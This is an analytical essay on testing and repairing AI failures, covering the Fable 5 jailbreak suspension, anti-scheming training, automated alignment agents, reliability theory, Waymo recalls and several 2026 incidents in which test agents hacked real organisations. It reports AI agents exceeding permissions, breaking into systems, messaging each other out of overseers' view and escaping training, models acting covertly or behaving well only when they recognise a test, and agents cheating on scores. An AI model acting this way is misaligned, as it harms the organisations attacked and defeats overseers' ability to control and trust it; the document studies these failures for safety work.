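Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and withdrew Fable 5 three days later because of a government order. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

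The public explanation of the order therefore comes mainly from the company it affected. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed how severe the bypass was, but not that it had occurred. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, nobody could release a new model. It had an obvious interest in saying so, although anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the model comparison.

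The order applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. With such a check, it could have limited only some accounts.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 18 to 19 days after the suspension. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic does not say it retrained Fable 5 itself.

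Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but does not give the number of attempts or the results for variations on the technique. It also says researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for a recall looks weak. The company does not say whether the government made the new classifier a condition of lifting the order.

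The dispute was partly about severity, for which the industry had no common scale. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools. It might score higher on how easily someone can turn it into a real attack because, as Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which takes little skill.

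### Testing the repair

After fixing a failure, a developer needs to find out whether the fix works on the original case and on similar ones, and use regression tests to check whether it has broken anything else.

Suppose the retailer had tried a quicker correction on Saturday night, by adding an instruction never to explain how to bypass a thermal cut-out. It then runs four sets of tests with these invented results:

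| Test set | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original question, asked 100 times | 4 dangerous answers | 0 dangerous answers |
| 50 rewordings, each asked 20 times | 38 dangerous answers | 21 dangerous answers |
| 300 conversations that exposed earlier, unrelated faults | 0 failures | 2 failures |
| 500 harmless questions about heaters | 10 unhelpful answers | 85 unhelpful answers |

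The fix passes the test that prompted it, with 100 safe answers in a row to the original question. If the failure rate were still 4%, the chance of that would be less than 2%. However, more than half the dangerous answers to the rewordings remain. The new instruction refers to the cut-out by name, but the remaining ones go to customers who describe only the symptom, such as one who asks how to keep a heater running all night when it "keeps switching itself off".

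A retest needs rewordings that the people who wrote the fix have not seen. If they adjust the instruction until it passes all 50 rewordings they have, they have only shown that it works on those 50. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the fix could still fail on others.

The two returning failures also need attention. Perhaps the new instruction conflicts with an older one about refunds for faulty heaters. Without the regression tests, the retailer would probably have learned about the failures from customers.

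The last row of the table shows the loss in usefulness. Unhelpful answers to harmless questions have risen from 2% to 17%. Some of those questions matter for safety. A customer whose heater cuts out may need to know that something is blocking the vent, and an assistant that refuses to discuss cut-outs can't tell them.

Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff to bring back Fable 5. It designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. This safety margin was already larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

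Anthropic later loosened some of these limits. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update reduced how often the system switched to a less capable model on biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The Amazon researchers mostly used Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in June, so much of what they obtained might now be permitted.

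Some of the 60% therefore comes from a change in the rules, and the figure does not separate that from improvements in the classifier. A fall in false alarms also does not show how many dangerous requests now get through. To judge a change in a safeguard, readers need both the false alarm rate and the rate at which dangerous requests get through, measured under the same definition of a dangerous request.

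Safety and usefulness can sometimes improve together. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so that caution affects everyone else less. If the flags are wrong, though, some innocent users will get worse service without knowing why.

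### Does training out a failure work?

Changing a model's instructions or adding filters works around a fault. Retraining is meant to remove the fault, so its success is harder to verify. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI used retraining to try to remove *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned with its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

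The researchers looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and deception, and require a model that can't comply to refuse and report the problem. OpenAI hoped that reasoning from general principles would carry over to situations the training had not included.

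To check this, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments. Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2. Such deception might be a false claim to have fixed a user's code. OpenAI measured the two results differently, so they are not directly comparable. The company did not fully understand why this smaller reduction was not larger.

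One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognised the test. OpenAI did not estimate how large that part is.

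A model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it can produce the same test results. The researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the models' reasoning, which works only while that reasoning is readable and accurately reflects how the models choose their actions. The results are good evidence that training can reduce detectable covert behaviour, but weaker evidence of how the models would behave when nothing indicated that they were being checked.

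### Letting AI agents search for the fix

Retraining also takes researchers' time, because they have to propose a method, run it and check for side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. Two of the three were affiliated with Anthropic. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and claims that a source does not support, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

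The agents had up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier results, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests for the failure in question.

For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

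(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model resisted flattery in 60% of cases and a fix raised this to 90%, the fix closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares from n tests together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This made it hard for an agent to score well by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others.

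For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the treated models did better in almost every comparison. But when the agents optimised for only one safety test, the result did not generalise. The retailer's instruction about cut-outs failed in much the same way.

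The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap and also addressed a likely side effect. Training a model to stick to its beliefs under pressure can teach it to contradict whatever the user adds or to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

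The researchers disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. Those checks might not detect damage to other skills, such as writing or coding.

The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scores were noisy, so the highest of that many was probably partly luck.

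Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. People retesting a repair can make the same mistake by running a borderline test until it passes. Setting the number of runs and the pass mark in advance prevents this.

In a trial closer to real use, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Fixing one failure can worsen another, so the agent had to work on all ten failures together. The researchers rejected methods that clearly worsened any of them, made the model more aware of tests, or caused it to refuse harmless requests more often. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with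 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples.

That result is promising, but the agent had been optimising for the same audit that produced the score. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader concern that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer might then trust a repair that had not worked, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

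The method also needs a test for the failure before the agents can start, but after a new kind of incident, the developer may have only a handful of bad conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples into a realistic test, but they leave that to future work.

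## Whether repeated repair makes a system safer

Repairing one fault leaves the undiscovered ones in place. If staff fix each fault as it appears, the system should gradually become safer, but it isn't clear how quickly, or whether failures will become less frequent while use is growing. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives an upper limit on the failure rate of ordinary software. The limit depends only on how many faults the software had at release and how much it has been used since.

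### Deriving the limit

Suppose a program has *N* faults, and each causes failures at its own average rate, λ, per unit of use. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that someone notices every failure and immediately removes the fault behind it. They also assume that removing one fault doesn't change the others' rates and that people keep using the program in the same way, so each fault's λ stays the same.

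The probability that a fault has caused no failure after *t* units of use is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Only in that case is the fault still in the program, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λ × e^(−λt)

This is small for a very common fault, because someone has almost certainly found and removed it. It is also small for a very rare fault, which hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

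e^(−λt) × (1 − λt) = 0

The solution is λ = 1/t, the rate of a fault that would cause one failure, on average, in the use so far. Putting 1/t back into the first expression gives 1/(e × t). No single fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together contribute at most

N / (e × t)

Suppose the retailer's assistant has 1,000 faults at launch and meets all the assumptions. If *t* is measured in days of use at the launch level, the limit after 100 days at that level is 1,000/(2.718 × 100), or about 3.7 failures a day.

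Suppose use doubles every 90 days. By day *s*, daily use is 2^(s/90) times its launch level, and total use is about 130 × (2^(s/90) − 1) days of use at the launch level, where 130 is 90/ln 2. The limit on failures per use falls as total use rises, but daily use also grows, so the limit on failures per day eventually levels off at 1,000/(2.718 × 130), or about 2.8.

| Days since launch | Limit on failures per day, constant use | Limit on failures per day, use doubling every 90 days |
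|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 180 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 360 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 720 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Each use still gets much safer. In the growing system, the limit per use falls by a factor of about 220 between day 100 and day 720. But use grows by a factor of about 120, so the daily limit falls by less than half.

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. With perfect repair, 1,000 faults can cause at most 1,000 failures, so at 2.8 failures a day the faults would run out in just under a year. Whether failures continue at a steady rate depends on how many of the faults are rare.

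### Why rare faults take so long to find

In a program with one fault, the expected failure rate falls exponentially with testing, but large programs improve much more slowly. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) tried to explain why in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. In data from IBM's mainframe operating systems, among others, the failure rate after *t* tests was roughly *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so ten times as much testing cut the failure rate only to about a tenth.

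Some faults in a large program cause failures far more often than others. Testers quickly find the ones that cause a failure every hundred uses, then the ones that cause a failure every thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing reveals about as many faults as the last, but takes ten times as long.

In the example, failures therefore do plateau, though below the ceiling. If the 1,000 faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of rarity, about 60 come to light each time total use doubles. With use doubling every 90 days, that would be about 0.7 failures a day for around four years. Under constant use, each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the one before, so failures become less frequent.

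Brady and colleagues also show that debugging removes the smallest number of faults needed to pass the tests. The rest stay in the program, and a change in how people use it can expose them. In the researchers' experience, when one team passes software it has tested to another, the second team often finds important bugs quickly. Opening the retailer's assistant to a new group of customers could expose faults in the same way.

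Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with records from real software. In three experimental programs with 31 known faults in total, most times between failures were better than the limit. The one result that was far worse came from a faulty correction. Telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, but their reliability dropped at times, apparently when new exchanges opened and people used the software differently.

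This is encouraging, but the researchers had to guess how many faults the exchanges contained, and they assumed 1.5 times the number already known. They also note that much of their data came from high-volume industrial systems, where the assumptions are most likely to hold.

### Why AI models don't fit the assumptions

People often don't notice when an AI fails, and a fix may not remove the cause. If a fault has to cause *d* failures on average before it is removed, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit is *d* times as high. Suppose the retailer hears about only one dangerous answer in 50. After 100 days of constant use, its limit is 184 failures a day instead of 3.7. If half of its fixes also fail, the limit doubles to 368.

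Fixes can also cause new faults, as happened when Anthropic replaced an old workaround in 2025 and exposed an error in a compiler. If every five fixes introduce one new fault on average, a developer that starts with 1,000 faults must fix 1,250 in total. If every fix introduces one, fixing faults does not reduce their number. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty correction makes little difference in the long run, because continued use also exposes the new fault. This is less reassuring if the developer changes the system every week, because some faults will always be new. Retraining can also alter many behaviours at once, so removing one fault may well make others more common.

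Ordinary changes in use are less of a problem for the theory. If customers ask about heaters in winter and fans in summer, failures may jump when the season changes, but the limit applies again once the assistant has been used in both seasons.

The limit relies on rare faults doing little harm, but attackers look for the faults that remain and can trigger them often. Suppose a dangerous answer appears once in ten million ordinary conversations. At 200,000 conversations a week, the retailer should expect it about once a year. If someone posts a prompt that reliably produces the answer, 500 people could get it in an afternoon.

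Replacing the model sets *t* back to zero. If the new model also has 1,000 faults and the developer replaces it after 100 days, the limit never falls below 3.7 failures a day under constant use. Launching the new model to a larger audience doesn't help, because staff find faults sooner but more people run into them, and the two effects cancel. But the developer keeps its regression tests and training data, so it rarely starts from scratch.

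*N* is the hardest number to establish. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in ordinary software from its length, but a model's weights are not lines of code that someone wrote. If each wording that gets a dangerous answer counts as a separate fault, *N* may be practically unlimited. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, and find that testing and correction then leave the failure rate unchanged. Repair works on a model only if each fix also covers many untested inputs. Some fixes do, as happened in the experiments with automated researchers when the agents had to pass several tests for the same failure. But nobody can yet put a reliable number into the formula for a general-purpose model.

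### Waymo's record, counted in miles

Driverless taxis are a better test of repeated repair. Waymo, a sister company of Google, owns its whole fleet, so it can correct every car without waiting for customers to install updates, and it measures exposure in miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million each quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

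Waymo itself compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and human crashes from police records. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026), the company adjusts the human figures for location and road type, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day.

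People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%.

For crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%, or 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. This implies about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

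Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, identified the reported crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have told the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

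Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections from critics. Some say that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old ones mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Even David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers current data collection too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion.

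Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure. California data show that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile looks better than it would if only occupied cars were compared. But the lack of passengers can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

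It is harder to tell whether the cars are getting safer. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, in December 2025, so the next 100 million miles were about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that expansion hasn't made the cars more dangerous, but it doesn't show that six more months of repairs made them safer. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that the rate of crashes of all kinds per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. As use of the assistant in the example grows, its total failures could also rise even if each use becomes less risky.

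### Whether Waymo's corrections held

In late 2025, Waymo updated its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It said in November that every affected car had the fix, and issued a formal recall in December. But most of the violations NHTSA knows about happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

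Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since then, and schools were closed for part of that time. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone sees it and reports it.

Waymo's fix for freeway construction zones also failed to prevent further incidents. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June, after at least 13 incidents in which a car drove onto a closed highway. The cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

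California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes on 20 November and was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall affected the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. By then, the fault had caused more than 13 failures, so *d* can be well above one even when a company counts its exposure and controls every car.

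A second recall that day concerned a much rarer situation, in which a police officer directed a Waymo car at an intersection, something briefly obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision. A tester could easily drive for years without encountering that situation.

Waymo's restrictions on flooded roads may not have been enough either. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded road, and Waymo tightened its weather controls and updated the whole fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

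The crash statistics show almost none of this, because they exclude freeways and cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall even if a particular fault persists after a repair. The developer of a general-purpose model should likewise report whether each known failure has come back, as well as the overall failure rate.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

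Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions, each fault causes one failure before anyone removes it. That may be tolerable when the failure is bad advice about returns, but not when it kills millions of people or leaves nobody able to correct the system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people have to get the aims of a dangerously powerful AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure at that level would kill everyone. Developers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like, but methods that work there may stop working on a system capable of defeating its makers.

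Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their comparisons is with space probes. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but after launch it is out of reach and faces conditions that their tests could only partly reproduce.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that there would be a first critical try. He disagreed that people could learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment likewise relies on weaker systems failing for the same reasons as stronger ones, but in smaller ways.

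A long record without a catastrophe doesn't settle whether repeated repair makes a system safer. Suppose people have used a model a billion times without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in a billion. If use doubles every 90 days, the next 90 days will bring roughly another billion uses, so the record gives little assurance about that period.

Small failures can reveal more than a clean record because they show what can go wrong, but a warning alone may not produce a reliable fix. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes many times without hurting anyone, which was a clear warning that one might hit a road worker. The company acted on it, but its fix failed. OpenAI also learned from its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but a model in training still escaped in September.

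How well either argument applies depends on what people can still do after the first serious failure and on whether milder versions of that failure are likely to come first.

| Failure | After the first serious case | Milder versions beforehand | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about returns | The retailer can correct the advice and refund customers | Many | Repeated repair |
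| Dangerous advice about heaters | The victim's injury may be permanent, but the retailer can protect others | Probably, if someone looks for them | Early warning |
| An agent that exceeds its permissions | Depends on what it reached | Common so far | Early warning, while people can still stop the agent |
| Instructions that help someone make a pathogen | Nobody can recall them once they circulate | Blocked attempts and partial jailbreaks | No second attempt for the release itself, though earlier attempts help improve safeguards |
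| A model that hides its aims until it can escape control | Possibly nothing | Perhaps none that people can recognise | No second attempt |

The disagreement centres on the last row. A model that behaves well only because it can't yet succeed at misbehaving would have a good record, which the developer could mistake for evidence that its repairs had worked. Christiano's reply is strongest if weaker models try to deceive people but do it badly, so that researchers can catch them and study why. Even then, as with OpenAI's training against covert actions, a fall in detected deception could partly reflect models becoming better at recognising tests.

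## Sharing findings across developers, evaluators and governments

Waymo can correct its whole fleet without telling anyone else, whereas the retailer can correct only its own assistant. Limiting that assistant to manufacturers' manuals makes the retailer's customers safer, but other shops that use the same model may still be passing on the repair forum's heater advice. They are unlikely to fix the problem unless somebody tells them about it.

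### What a useful warning contains

Another shop needs to know more than that "the AI gives dangerous advice." It needs to know which versions of the assistant have the fault and what tools and instructions surround the model, because an assistant without web access may not have the fault. It also needs to know that the fault appears when a customer describes a heater that keeps cutting out and the assistant opens a page on the forum. To judge the severity, it needs to know that the advice could start a fire, that 12 customers got it, and that the assistant repeated it in four of 100 attempts.

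The retailer should add evidence, such as the conversations after removing customers' details. It should also include the correction and the results of retests on the original question and rewordings of it.

Most of this information is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about Claude models that broke into three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic named two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and described the third as an internal research model. It explained that the models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, when they did. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

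Anthropic found the intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so that figure is a poor guide to the rate in other tests. To protect the organisations, the company did not name them and withheld most of the transcripts. Outsiders therefore could not check its account of what the models believed, although it was arranging for METR to read all the transcripts.

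Fixes can be the hardest thing to verify. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said it had fixed a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards. But the UK's AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If a developer wants others to rely on a fix, it has to give them time to test the version it will deploy.

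### Choosing how to share a finding

A private warning is best when publishing the details would help attackers before a fix is ready. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and reported them to the company, which fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, which led to more than a dozen reports. However, the recipient of a private warning may do nothing, and nobody else will know. Security researchers therefore often set a date on which they will publish anyway.

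Public disclosure makes more sense when the person giving the warning can't identify everyone affected, or when users need to protect themselves. It doesn't have to include instructions for repeating the failure. The retailer could announce that its assistant gave unsafe advice about heaters, but leave out how to bypass a cut-out.

Incident databases collect many such reports. The public AI Incident Database, for example, draws largely on news coverage. A shop about to launch an assistant could look up what has gone wrong with similar ones. But a database usually doesn't record how much the systems were used, so it can't provide a failure rate, and the number of entries may rise simply because more people are reporting.

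Joint testing is useful when one party has the model and another has better tests for a particular danger. Published research takes longer, often months, but it gives others a method they can repeat and criticise. When OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert actions in 2025, they found them in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as well as in OpenAI's own models. A private warning about one model would not have revealed that other developers' models had the same problem.

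### How OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began with OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, warning signs had been building for two months. In May, agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal software service, and some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

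The service failed on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff took it offline and, on 6 July, privately reported the flaw involved to its maker, JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same software.

The private warning gave JFrog enough information to fix one flaw. But the people leading OpenAI's incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. A report that covered the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaw might have led them to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

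AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July. On 20 July it concluded that its agents were probably behind the breach and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped OpenAI make the connection, because OpenAI could compare a known breach with its own records.

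OpenAI published its technical report in August, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. METR's report of 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Other developers can use this finding to check whether their own tests encourage agents to look for the scoring program.

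### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin its own review on 23 July. It found signs of a problem that day and stopped its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. It sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they might never have learned of them without OpenAI's disclosure.

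Irregular, a company that several developers use to test their models, ran the environment where the tests had taken place. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website because of a misconfigured test. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August and added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The timing suggests that Anthropic's review led to these discoveries too, though neither OpenAI nor Meta is known to have confirmed it.

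AISI found other cases through its own security monitoring, which picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July during a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

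Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Seven weeks before the disclosure, Anthropic had urged other developers to review their past tests. Peer disclosure may have encouraged Google to review its own tests, but the newspaper's inquiry is the known prompt for going public.

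After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By late September, four developers had reported intrusions, which makes a pattern much more plausible. However, three of them had used the same testing company, so the reports are not four independent pieces of evidence. A shared supplier can warn several developers at once, but one mistake by that supplier can also affect them all.

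The organisation that suffers an intrusion cares most about how soon it hears. These three cases differed considerably:

| Case | When access occurred | Discovery of the agents' role | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | August | 10 September |

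In the Medicare case, at least ten days passed between discovery and notification, compared with about a day for Hugging Face and three for Anthropic's cases. Investigators sometimes need time to establish which systems an agent reached, but an organisation can change its passwords and search its own logs before they finish. A brief early warning is therefore worth sending even if some of it later turns out to be wrong.

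Sometimes nobody knows whose AI agent caused an incident. On 28 September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The website's operators could use that warning immediately, but a developer would need more evidence to identify and correct the model.

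### What other developers could do with the information

Anthropic turned its findings into practices that it asks outside testers to follow when they use its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Testers should normally block internet access and verify the block before every test. They should check that the task is possible, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because if the second statement is wrong, the model may treat real websites as part of the exercise, as Claude did.

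Anthropic also used OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach in an experiment. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating could earn a high score, then placed it in simulations based partly on the breach and the AISI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

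This is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the breach at OpenAI. In the experiment, another language model simulated the outside world, and Anthropic deliberately chose the flawed environments. Still, the experiment gives other developers something specific to look for in their own training, which a bare announcement of a breach would not have done.

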